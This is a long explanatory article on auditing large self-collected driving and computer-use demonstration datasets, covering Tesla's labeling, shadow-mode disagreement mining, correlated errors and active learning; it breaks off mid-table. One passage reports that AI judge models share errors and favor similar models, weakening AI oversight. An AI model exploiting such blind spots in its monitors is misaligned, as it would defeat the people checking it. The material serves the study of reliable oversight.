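# Auditing large self-collected behavioral datasets when humans cannot label the errors

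## What is being checked, and why can people not check it all?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded behavior. A company collects demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions somebody took in them, and trains a model, called a policy, to choose similar actions in similar situations. Some companies hire people to give demonstrations under instruction. A company whose products are already in use can collect them more cheaply by recording what its customers and machines do all day. Nobody tells the people in this self-collected data what to demonstrate, and most of them are just trying to get home or finish a task.

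The best-known case is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described it in a talk transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) as one large neural network that takes in raw video from the car's cameras and outputs the next action. By his estimate, thirty seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, the small units of data a network processes, and the output is roughly two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. The network learns much of this from recordings of people driving, though Tesla also uses simulation and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

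The same scheme works for software. Suppose an office worker opens an invoice, types the amount into an accounting form and presses "Submit", while a program records the screen before each step and the click or keystroke that followed. A model trained on thousands of such recordings can predict the next click from the current screen. In a later talk, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy described "digital Optimus", a computer-using agent of this general type. He grouped it with Tesla's cars and humanoid robot because all three turn a large stream of sensor data into a few actions.

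### The recorded action is the label

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the whole matter as prediction. For each recorded moment *i* the network receives the situation *s* and has to predict the action *a* that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Here N is the number of recorded moments, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action *a* in situation *s*. The loss shrinks as the policy assigns more probability to the demonstrator's actions, whether or not those actions were right.

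In image classification, a person labels a photograph after it is taken, for example as "bicycle", and a second person can check the label against the photograph. In a driving demonstration, the label is the pressure of the driver's foot on the brake, so a demonstrator's mistake is also a labeling mistake. If the driver brakes too late, the label for that moment is wrong, and training pushes the policy toward braking late. To find the mistake, an auditor needs a trusted label, which is a further judgment of the record that is accurate enough to treat as the truth. Almost no self-collected data has trusted labels.

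### Kinds of error

A method that finds one kind of error in a record can be useless for finding another. Five kinds matter here. The examples in the table are invented, except for the overlapping vehicles and the close following, which both occur in real traffic data.

| Kind of error | In driving | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong annotation or instruction attached to sound behavior | Detection software marks overlapping vehicles where the traffic was normal | The task description reads "pay the March invoice", but the worker was asked for April's and paid it correctly |
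| Noisy execution | The driver wanders a little within the lane | The pointer overshoots a button and comes back |
| Wrong action at a decisive moment | The driver pulls out in front of a cyclist | The worker presses "Delete" instead of "Archive" |
| Failure recorded as a success | A near miss ends without contact, and the trip counts as uneventful | The server rejects the form after the recording stops, and the log lists the task as done |
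| Unsafe behavior that most people share | The driver follows the next car too closely | The worker clicks through security warnings unread |

Errors from noisy execution scatter around the right action, so much of the error cancels out over many recordings. Shared unsafe behavior is a systematic error that recurs in the same kind of situation, so a larger dataset only contains more of it.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found two kinds of error in a single measurement. The study used traffic recordings published by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and scored more than 14 million data points for compliance with the rule on safe following distance, where 1 means full compliance. The overall score was 0.867. A little over half of the drivers kept the rule strictly, and the rest broke it to some extent, but hardly any scored below 0.4. At the very bottom of the scale,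 the count rose slightly again. The researchers found perception errors there, mostly scenes with overlapping vehicle detections. Some of the lowest scores therefore came from faulty annotations, while the real habit of following too closely showed up in the middle of the scale. An auditor who inspected only the extreme scores could have corrected the annotations and left the examples of following too closely in the data.

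### How much of it people could watch

Elluswamy said in the 2025 talk that Tesla refines "500 years of driving" into a training set. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, which draws on his post about the talk, says the fleet generates that much every day, or about 4.4 million hours.

Against this stand the data labelers, the staff who watch and annotate clips. A Reuters investigation of May 2026, which Carrier Management republished in full, put the labeling workforce at Tesla's Utah office at about 300 by the time the company launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. If each of them watched driving in real time for eight hours, they would get through 2,400 hours a day:

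2,400 ÷ 4,383,000 ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%

That is one hour in every 1,800. To watch everything Tesla would need some 550,000 people.

The estimate's figure of eight hours of viewing is high. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* gives the labelers' minimum working time as five to seven hours, depending on the role, and annotating a clip takes longer than watching it. The estimate also leaves out labelers Tesla has had in other places, including Buffalo and Palo Alto, but ten times the staff would still cover only about half a percent.

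Most of this driving is never stored. Elluswamy said there was more of it than Tesla could ever save, so Tesla uses automatic tests to pick out moments worth keeping, such as those where a model's prediction differs from what happened. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that only one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, Teslarati reported. If the same share of hours is useful, the fleet produces around 440 useful hours a day, which 300 people could watch in about an hour and a half each.

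The volume problem remains even after software has picked 440 hours out of 4.4 million. People can check the hours the filter kept, but nobody looks at what it discarded, and a filter that searches for rare events is not designed to keep ordinary driving with ordinary faults. The kept hours also accumulate over years of collection, and watching them once at normal speed is far from enough to produce trusted labels.

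### What the recording leaves out

More reviewers would not help when the record lacks the fact they need to judge a case. Former labelers told Reuters about clips of Teslas failing to brake on freeway off-ramps, including one that hit a concrete wall. The footage did not show whether anyone was hurt.

Less dramatic gaps are probably more common. *Article 39*, part of Tesla's public safety dashboard, states that the company's fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, lighting or scene complexity, because Tesla cannot yet directly break down its fleet's telemetry (the measurements that cars report as they drive) by all these conditions. A reviewer with only those measurements might see that a driver stayed two seconds behind the car ahead at 60 miles per hour, but not whether the road was too icy for that to be safe. Similarly, in office work, a screen recording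 of a clerk overriding a customer's credit limit looks the same whether or not a manager had just approved it by phone.

### Stop signs

The other two obstacles would remain even with unlimited staff and perfect recordings. Reviewers may share the habit they are supposed to catch, and people may disagree about what the right action was. Both problems occur at American stop signs.

US law requires drivers to come to a complete stop at stop signs, but many slow down, look and roll on. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults*, a study of recorded driving, defines a full stop as a speed of approximately zero near the stop line, a rolling stop as clear braking with a speed between zero and five miles per hour, and anything faster as no stop.

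Estimates of how often drivers come to a full stop vary considerably by source. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive with Elluswamy in a prototype of FSD version 12, the first version to replace most hand-written driving code with a network trained on video. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first said that about 5% of people stop fully, and Elluswamy corrected him. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Elluswamy's figure, from Tesla's own data, was only 0.5%.

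Older roadside studies found far more full stops, though they were still the exception. azbikelaw's *Stop Sign Compliance* collects several of these studies, including one with a full-stop rate of 24.1% and one where compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were around. The gap may arise because the figures count different things. Notebookcheck gives the 0.5% as the share of drivers who stop fully at *all* stop signs, and a driver who stops fully one time in five, independently each time, would do so at three signs in a row less than 1% of the time.

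Suppose Tesla's figure is accurate, and 199 out of 200 drivers cross the line at 4 miles per hour while one stops. A network trained by behavior cloning to predict the average speed would learn 3.98 miles per hour, and one trained to pick the most common action would never stop. More recordings in the same proportion would change neither result.

Musk said during the drive that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Neither Kothari, Notebookcheck, nor the account of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* reports that Tesla had trouble finding clips of full stops, and there is little reason to expect that it did. At one full stop per 200 stop signs, a fleet that passed a million stop signs a day would record 5,000 full stops, which could be found from speed data alone.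 It is harder to know that the recordings need rebalancing, but in this case the law required full stops and regulators had insisted on them. Even after this training, the car slowed at one stop sign during the same livestream without halting and drove over the painted line.

This learned habit differs from the "rolling stop" function that Tesla's engineers wrote deliberately, and over which Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in January 2022. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions for the function. The driver had to have enabled it, the intersection had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving below 5.6 miles per hour. The system also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the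 intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped. Tesla removed the function with a software update. A rolling stop that a network has learned from customers' driving has no list of conditions and no switch, so the developer has to change the training (or add some outside restraint) and then test whether the habit has gone.

People disagreed about whether the rolling stop was an error. NHTSA's recall report says that entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of collision. Musk replied that "there were no safety issues", since the car only crept forward when the view was clear (Claims Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in Streetsblog California's *Why Tesla Can Program Its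 Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) that this assumes the car will detect everyone who could be hurt, even though somebody may step out from behind a bush and unfinished software has defects.

Koopman's objection also applies to imitation, perhaps with more force. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may have checked both sides first, but the exterior cameras record only the roll. A policy could copy the roll without making any equivalent check.

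Crash statistics do not settle the dispute over rolling stops. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) cites older figures of about 700,000 crashes a year at American stop-sign intersections, nearly a third of them with injuries, and an estimate that violations caused almost 70%. But "violation" covers both drivers who never slowed down and those who crept through an empty intersection. On the other side, a contribution on 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* argues that countries that rely on yield signs and roundabouts, where drivers may roll through if the way is clear, have better safety records than the United States. Countries differ in much besides their signs, and though the comparison is a fair point against stop signs, it is a weaker defense of rolling through them where other road users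 expect a stop.

Drivers mostly see no problem with rolling stops, judging by the Tesla users who mentioned them in the interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023). One called the rolling stop "a natural normal thing to do" in some places. Another said that almost everyone does it when the intersection is clear, and had begun to use FSD less because the car now stopped fully. Labelers come from the same population, so a labeler asked whether a clip of a rolling stop looks like competent driving will likely say yes. A second labeler will probably agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that the label is reliable.

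The usual tests of a finished system can miss the habit too. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that a driving model can systematically break traffic rules and still score almost perfectly on conventional benchmarks, which measure things like collisions and whether the car reaches its destination.

The law defines what to do at a stop sign, but much of driving has no such standard. Elluswamy gives the example of braking for an obstacle. Braking too early is slow, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the best moment depends on speed and situation. He also shows a car moving into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which most people would probably accept but a strict rule would forbid. He concludes that such preferences are too hard to write as code and that a network should learn them from human data. The results can only be as good as the human driving in that data, and he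 said in the 2026 talk that some drivers are dangerous and "do horrible things for no good reason". A person or an automated system therefore still has to decide which drivers to copy.

### Human review at Tesla

Tesla's early approach was to copy good drivers. According to Isaacson, Musk told the labelers in Buffalo to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) adds that staff graded the clips and used only those that met this standard. The instruction is short and easy to understand, and it should remove reckless and jerky driving. But passengers give stars for a smooth and pleasant ride, and probably few would take one away for a gentle rolling stop.

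According to InsideEVs, some of the 17 current and former Tesla labelers interviewed by Business Insider said they had been told to disregard signs banning U-turns or right turns on red, so that the car would drive like a human and not like a robot following rules. One worker, employed at the Buffalo office at the time, told Business Insider that this happened "some times" and made colleagues uncomfortable, Futurism reports. If these accounts are right, a clip of a car ignoring such a sign could pass review even when the labeler noticed the sign, because the labeler was following instructions.

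The Reuters investigation, the fullest account of the work, is based on interviews with nine former labelers and one former self-driving engineer. Reuters did not see the videos they described, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Most of the clips showed cars driving on FSD, with people sometimes taking over, so the interviews are better evidence of how Tesla reviewed its system's mistakes than of how it graded human demonstrations.

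The labelers said they saw only the clips that managers assigned to them. Near misses with pedestrians went to a separate group in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", whose members had special permission to watch them. There may be good reasons for such limits, since an earlier Reuters report found that Tesla employees had shared customers' private footage among themselves. But a labeler who sees only assigned clips cannot tell whether a fault is rare or happens every day.

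Priorities also shifted. Five of the former labelers described a disjointed workplace with high turnover that followed directives from Musk and the engineers. Four former employees said that new projects often began with a news report or a social-media post. One project, on sunlight blinding the cameras, began with a video in which the reflection off a passenger's watch had shut FSD down. Three said that in the months before the Austin launch, the Utah department worked mainly on making that one test go smoothly. Data chosen this way is not a random sample, so Tesla could not work out how common each fault was even from a complete record of what the labelers found.

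Speeding is the most awkward case, because reviewers did find the problem. Five of the former employees said clips regularly showed cars on FSD exceeding the speed limit, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One said Teslas often went 20 to 30 mph over the limit after the company introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode, and another reported a car going 60 in a 25 mph zone.

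## What does shadow-mode disagreement reveal about the data?

Tesla's labelers could judge only the clips that software had selected from a far larger stream. One way to select clips is shadow mode, in which a driving model runs in the car while a person drives. The model continuously computes what it would do, but it doesn't control the steering or pedals. When its choice differs from the driver's, the car can record the moment and send it back. Selecting records by these differences is called disagreement mining.

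Tesla described the practice in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length in February 2018. In hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compares them with its existing driver assistance and with "how drivers actually drive". That comparison uses the driver as the standard for testing the feature, whereas an auditor of driving data needs a model that exposes the driver's mistakes. The log entry looks the same in both cases, and whether it helps the auditor depends on who judges the difference and where the model's training data came from.

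### From a silent model to an uploaded clip

Suppose a driver approaches a line of stopped cars at 40 miles per hour with a foot still on the accelerator. The silent model receives the same camera images and outputs moderate braking. Software in the car checks whether the difference between the two accelerations exceeds a threshold. If it does, the car saves the video from around that moment with the speed, steering and pedal data, and uploads it when it has a connection. A person or another program then decides whether and how to use the clip. If the threshold is too low, the servers fill with trivial differences in pedal pressure, and if it is too high, the software misses a driver who brakes half a second late.

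The test that decides whether to save a moment is a trigger, and not every trigger compares the model with the driver. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes one that searches for a type of scene. (Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's AI work at the time.) One of the patent's examples is the exit of a tunnel:

1. Engineers collect perhaps a few hundred images, some with tunnel exits and some without.
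2. They run the images through the driving network that the cars already use, and keep the output of one of its intermediate layers, such as the second to last.
3. They train a small classifier to give a high score to the outputs that came from tunnel exits.
4. Tesla sends the classifier to the cars over the air, without changing the driving software.
5. In each car, the classifier reads the same layer of the network as it runs. If the score passes a threshold and certain other conditions hold, the car uploads the images.
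6. People discard the false hits and annotate the rest, and engineers retrain the driving network on the result.

The network computes the intermediate layer anyway, so each classifier adds little computation, and a car can run 20 to 40 of them at once. The extra conditions can include the place, the time of day and whether the driver has just switched off automated driving. Engineers can also limit a car to one clip every 30 minutes.

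That limit gives Tesla more varied data, but it makes the clips unreliable for counting how often a behavior occurs. A driver who follows too closely all the way home might send one clip, and so might a driver who did it once. The need for starting examples also limits what triggers can find. Karpathy lists "driving patterns" among the things a trigger can look for, so Tesla could build one for close following, but only after somebody had recognized it as a problem and found examples.

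By 2021 Tesla had 221 triggers, according to Su's article in the Chinese outlet 42HOW, which describes a conference talk by Karpathy. Many had nothing to do with the driver. One fired when the radar detected an object and the camera did not, and another fired when the box the software drew around an object shook too much. Both belong to an older design that used radar and detected objects in a separate step.

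In the 2025 talk that CEO Interviews transcribed, Elluswamy named three ways of selecting data: explicit triggers, small neural networks that target specific scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with "what actually happened". This comparison covers two different tests. If the model predicted that a truck would stay in its lane and the truck moved over, the recording proves the model wrong. If the model predicted that the driver would slow down and the driver did not, the recording shows only the driver's choice, and treating that choice as the correct answer assumes that the driver was right.

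### Who was right?

A difference between driver and model has three possible explanations. In the example of the stopped cars, the driver may have been looking at a phone. The model may have mistaken a shadow for a car. Or the driver may like to brake later and had plenty of room, in which case both choices were acceptable. The log could contain the same numbers in all three cases. The same ambiguity arises when a silent software agent predicts that a clerk will search for an invoice by its number and the clerk scrolls down the list instead.

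Su writes that the usual version of shadow mode counts every difference between the driver and the algorithm as a mistake by the algorithm. Su argues that shadow mode needs a "god's eye view", because otherwise a driver's mistake can lead engineers to adjust the driving parameters in the wrong direction. Wang Haowei, an engineer whose speech Su summarizes, proposed treating a large difference as a sign that the driver has erred, for example by stepping on the accelerator instead of the brake, and a small one as a sign that the algorithm has something to learn.

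The rule probably works for mistaken pedals. It fails when a driver swerves around a child the model has not detected, because the difference is large but the driver is right. It would also teach the model every mild bad habit, because it always treats the driver as right when the difference is small. Some small differences are not mistakes by either the driver or the model. Cui Dixiao, a scientist Su quotes, gives the example of a driver who coasts to save fuel where the algorithm would not, a difference large enough to trigger an upload.

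Finding out whether the driver or the software was right can take a lot of work. Su reports that after an unexplained emergency brake, engineers go back through the perception data. Perception was at fault if the software detected an obstacle that was not there, and prediction was at fault if it expected a neighboring car to cut in and the car never did. Some faults never produce a disagreement. For example, object detection may fail for a moment and later processing may smooth over the gap, so that the model's choice still matches the driver's.

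A system that analyzes a recording can use what happened next to judge an earlier moment. *Technically Speaking* (2021), a series of posts by the robotaxi company Motional, describes comparing the car's perception system with a larger one that runs later in the cloud. The cloud system has more computing power and can skip forward in the recording. If a pedestrian walks behind a tree and comes out on the other side, the cloud system can infer that the pedestrian was there all along, while the car's system may have lost track. Where the two differ, Motional trains the car's system on the cloud system's answer.

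A later post in the series, Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022), explains how engineers search for such errors. Software turns each difference into an attribute, such as an object the car missed or the distance between a predicted path and the real one. It stores the attribute in a database along with hundreds of other facts about the scene, so an engineer can retrieve every scene with a large error with a simple query. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, where many pedestrians carry surfboards, it could look for the places where its existing models failed.

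This comparison is a good way to settle questions of fact, because the cloud system has information that the car lacked. It cannot settle how much room a driver should have left for the pedestrian, and it cannot reveal an object that both systems miss.

When the software drives and a person supervises, disagreement appears as a takeover. Motional picks problem areas for its simulations partly from brake taps, swerves and takeovers by its safety drivers. A takeover helps an engineer decide where to look, but it is ambiguous in the same way as a shadow-mode difference. For example, a driver who takes over because the car stops fully at a stop sign is overriding lawful behavior. The absence of a takeover is even weaker evidence, because the supervisor may not have noticed anything.

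Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tested whether a second machine could predict such moments. They had data on 6,500 occasions when either the driver or the first version of Tesla's Autopilot ended automated steering. They trained a separate network to predict steering angles from video, using recordings of Autopilot steering 16 Teslas, and measured how far its steering differed from Autopilot's over a short period. The differences predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labeled as tricky. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a test that flagged every moment would also score well. Still, the second network differed from Autopilot in difficult situations even though it had learned from Autopilot's own steering. A network trained to imitate another system does not match it everywhere, and it is least likely to do so in scenes that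 are rare in its training data.

The most relevant experiment for an auditor of human driving is in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment* (Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues, 2024). Insurers often score drivers by how many times they brake hard, which penalizes a driver who brakes for a child as much as one who was not paying attention. The researchers recorded three drives in a simulator and replayed them through Openpilot, an open-source driving system, to compare its desired speed with the driver's actual speed.

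In one drive, the driver braked gently behind two stationary buses. In the second, the driver kept going and braked hard at the last moment, and Openpilot's desired speed fell well before the driver's did. In the third, a bus came out from behind a wall and the driver had to brake hard. Openpilot's desired speed dropped at about the same moment as the driver's, because the wall had hidden the bus from the camera too. A test for hard braking alone would have flagged the last two drives, but the size of the disagreement distinguished the careless stop from the justified one.

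Three drives staged by one of the researchers show only that the idea can work. Driessen and colleagues do not assume that the AI is always right. They suggest that, over a long period, some drivers will consistently differ from it more than others. That could help find unusually bad drivers, though an unusually good driver would also differ from a mediocre model.

### The silent model never finds out

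Even someone who could judge each moment perfectly would have trouble evaluating a model in shadow mode, because the model's choices don't affect what happens next. At every step, the model receives a situation that the human driver created. Engineers call this open-loop testing.

Suppose a model's steering would move the car five centimeters to the right every second. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the difference between the model's steering and the driver's is always too small to fire a trigger. With the model in control, the car would be a meter off center after 20 seconds. Elluswamy warned in the 2025 talk that a model trained on lots of human driving may look "amazing" in open-loop tests and still not drive well.

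Open-loop comparison can also overstate disagreement. A model that would have slowed down five seconds earlier keeps outputting brake commands until the driver slows down, so the log records many large differences that all come from one decision. These differences would not have arisen if the model had been driving.

When the driver and the model disagree, the outcome is a poor guide to who was right. The recording includes the consequences of the driver's choice but not of the model's. Since most risky maneuvers end without a crash, a reviewer who judges by outcomes will usually side with the driver.

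Simulation can fill part of the gap. Elluswamy showed a neural network that generates the views from all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Tesla uses it to replay old failures with newer models. In one replay, the newer model began to move aside earlier for a pedestrian the car had originally passed a bit too closely. The simulator could in principle also start from a flagged moment and play out both choices, although the result would depend on whether the simulated traffic reacts as real traffic would. Elluswamy added that the simulator does not need examples of good driving to learn from. A clip of somebody driving onto the curb would be harmful to imitate, but the simulator can still learn from it what happens when a car does that.

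### How many of the flags are driver errors?

Suppose drivers make a mistake in 1% of clips and the model, independently, makes a mistake in 5%. Suppose also that when both are right, they still choose differently 3% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they make the same mistake, so no trigger fires. The left column of the table shows the results for a million clips. In the right column, the model has learned from the drivers and reproduces 80% of their mistakes, with everything else unchanged.

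| | Independent errors | Model has learned 80% of driver errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flags where only the driver erred | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Flags where only the model erred | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| Flags where both choices were acceptable | 28,215 | 28,215 |
| All flags | 87,215 (8.7% of clips) | 79,715 (8.0%) |
| Driver errors as a share of flags | 11% | 2.5% |
| Share of driver errors flagged | 95% | 20% |
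| Driver errors without a flag | 500 | 8,000 |

If errors are independent, disagreement would flag fewer than one clip in eleven and catch almost every driver error, though reviewers would go through about nine flags for each error they found. The unflagged clips would have an error rate of 0.05%.

If the model has learned the drivers' mistakes, removing the flagged clips barely lowers the error rate, from 1% in the whole dataset to 0.87% in the clips that remain. The company might not notice the problem, because the number of flags falls by about 9% and it could mistake that for progress.

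The left column also shows a risk in training on flagged clips. Driver errors make up 1% of all clips but 11% of the flagged ones. A company that assumes the driver is right, and trains on the flagged clips because they are the most informative, trains its model on eleven times the usual concentration of bad driving. It also gets many clips in which the driver was right and the model was wrong, which is the reason for collecting them. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on whether somebody sorts the flagged clips before training.

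The 1% is a guess, and public accounts offer little to replace it with. They describe shadow mode mainly as a way to find the model's failures and rare scenes. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes it as a way to detect "neural network inaccuracies" in Tesla's cars, and mentions filtering undesirable data before training only as something the approach makes possible. Elluswamy showed clips of manual driving in rare situations and recommended them as training data. His talk, Su's article and Motional's two posts give neither the rate of driver errors found nor the share of flags in which the human was wrong.

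### When agreement is evidence

The difference between the two columns comes down to why the driver and the model agree. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, worked out a case in which agreement proves that both sides are usually right. In their setting each example has a hidden correct label Y and two separate descriptions, or views, X₁ and X₂. In a text, for instance, X₁ might be a name, X₂ the words around it, and Y whether the name belongs to a person, a place or an organization. One rule guesses Y from the name alone and another from the surrounding words alone. The theory requires the views to be conditionally independent given the label:

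P(X₁, X₂ | Y) = P(X₁ | Y) · P(X₂ | Y)

Once we know that the name belongs to a person, knowing which person doesn't help us predict the surrounding words any better. The label is then the only thing that connects the two views, so if the rules agree far more often than they would by chance, both must be correlated with the label.

Let d be the share of cases in which the first rule gives a different answer when the second rule gives a particular one. With enough data, and if d is below one half for every possible answer, the first rule's error rate for that class is at most

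d / (1 − 2d)

If the rules differ in 5% of cases, the error rate is at most 5.6%. This bound requires no labels, but identifying which answer is which still takes a few, because two rules that both swapped "person" and "place" every time would agree perfectly.

Dasgupta and colleagues write that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice, and in shadow mode it is far from true. The driver and the model look at the same road at the same moment, so low sun that hides a cyclist from one may hide the cyclist from the other. The bigger problem is that the model learned to drive from drivers. It can pick up their habits through the training data, and the two will then agree because they share a habit, whether or not it is right. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends earlier co-training results to views that are not independent, so full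 independence is not always necessary. But comparing the driver's and the model's answers still cannot reveal an error that both always share.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much goes missing between those extremes. They studied language models that judge whether claims are true, but the algebra works for any two sources that can be right or wrong. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong at once in this share of cases:

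p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Dividing this by the smaller error rate gives the share of the more accurate source's errors that the comparison misses. With an error rate of 1% for drivers and 5% for the model, and again assuming that both make the same mistake when both are wrong, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Share of driver errors flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
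| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 8% |

A modest correlation of 0.3 between driver and model errors hides more than two thirds of the drivers' errors. Driver errors are rare, so the model can fail in most of the same clips even when the correlation is weak. In the example where the model had learned 80% of the drivers' mistakes, the correlation was only 0.32.

### How correlated are errors in practice?

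Measurements from outside driving suggest that sources are rarely independent, even when they did not learn from each other. The classic experiment is Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed writing the same safety-critical program several times and trusting the output when the versions agreed. Some also suggested testing programs this way, without checking the answers independently, which is very close to treating a clip as correct because no trigger fired.

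Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program for a simulated missile-defense system, without discussing it with each other, and ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 of the test cases, at least two versions failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One shared mistake concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

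*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs failed 131 times per million, compared with an average of 387 for a single program. A second opinion is still useful when its errors are correlated, but assuming independence would overstate its value.

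Fridman and colleagues also ran a test with known correct answers. Two image-recognition networks classified about 50,000 photographs and gave different answers for 23.3% of them. Reviewing just those photographs would have caught 57.6% of the first network's errors. The researchers were surprised by how differently the networks failed, but the networks also made many of the same mistakes. On 10.7% of all the photographs, both gave the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3%, and usually with different answers.

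For software agents, the second opinion on a recorded click or keystroke may well come from another language model. Here the evidence of shared errors is extensive:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.
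- Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. They also found that models acting as judges favor models that resemble them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better when the researchers checked both against an answer key.
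- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different providers make the same confident mistakes more often than chance would explain.

One remedy is to choose a reviewer from a different model family, which Gorbett and colleagues tested on 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the two models. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

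They also found that asking both models about a statement and its opposite can prove, without any labels, that the models share some errors. A reviewer of office recordings could ask whether a click completed the task, and separately whether it left the task unfinished. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the truth is. In the worst case just mentioned, this method could prove that at least 11% of the accepted claims were false. It misses every error that both models make consistently across the two questions, such as wrongly judging that "Delete" was the right button.

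A company can also audit its drivers with a model trained on other people's recordings, so that the model cannot have memorized the mistakes it is meant to catch. If one driver pulls out in front of a cyclist, a model trained on thousands of drivers who waited, but not on that clip, will probably choose differently, and the clip gets flagged. This separation is much less useful for finding common habits, because they are in everybody's recordings. Close following, for example, will be about as common in the half of the fleet used for training as in the half being audited.

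## When does active learning find errors?

Even in a favorable case, reviewers who checked every disagreement between driver and model would review about nine flags for each mistake they found. Active learning limits this work by having a model choose which examples a person should judge next. Researchers developed it to train better models with fewer labels, and it finds mistakes in existing data only if the auditor changes how the model chooses examples. Even then, it finds only the mistakes that the reviewer would recognize.

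### How a model chooses

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system that the chip company NVIDIA built for its self-driving work. One of their experiments went like this:

1. The researchers trained six networks on 100,000 road images in which people had marked cars, pedestrians, bicycles, signs and traffic lights.
2. The networks processed the remaining images, and a formula scored each image by how uncertain they were about it.
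3. The 200,000 images with the highest scores joined the training set, with labels from people.
4. The researchers trained new networks on the larger set and repeated the process.

After three rounds, a network trained on 402,000 different images, some of them repeated, scored 73.2 out of 100 for detection accuracy, compared with 69.0 for a network trained on all 850,000 images.

Several formulas can do the scoring. Let p_k be the probability that a model gives to option *k*, such as braking. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, and the examples with the highest entropy go to the labeler:

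H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The margin is the gap between the two most probable options, and the examples with the smallest gap go first:

M(p) = p_(1) − p_(2)

Mutual information needs several networks that engineers have trained separately. It takes the entropy of their average prediction p̄ and subtracts the average of their individual entropies:

I = H(p̄) − (1/E) Σ H(p^(e))

Here E is the number of networks. The result is zero if every network splits its probability evenly between the same two options. It is high if each network puts most of its probability on one option, but that option differs between networks.

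The three formulas can disagree about what a person should look at. In this invented example, two networks give percentages for braking, coasting and accelerating:

| Moment | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
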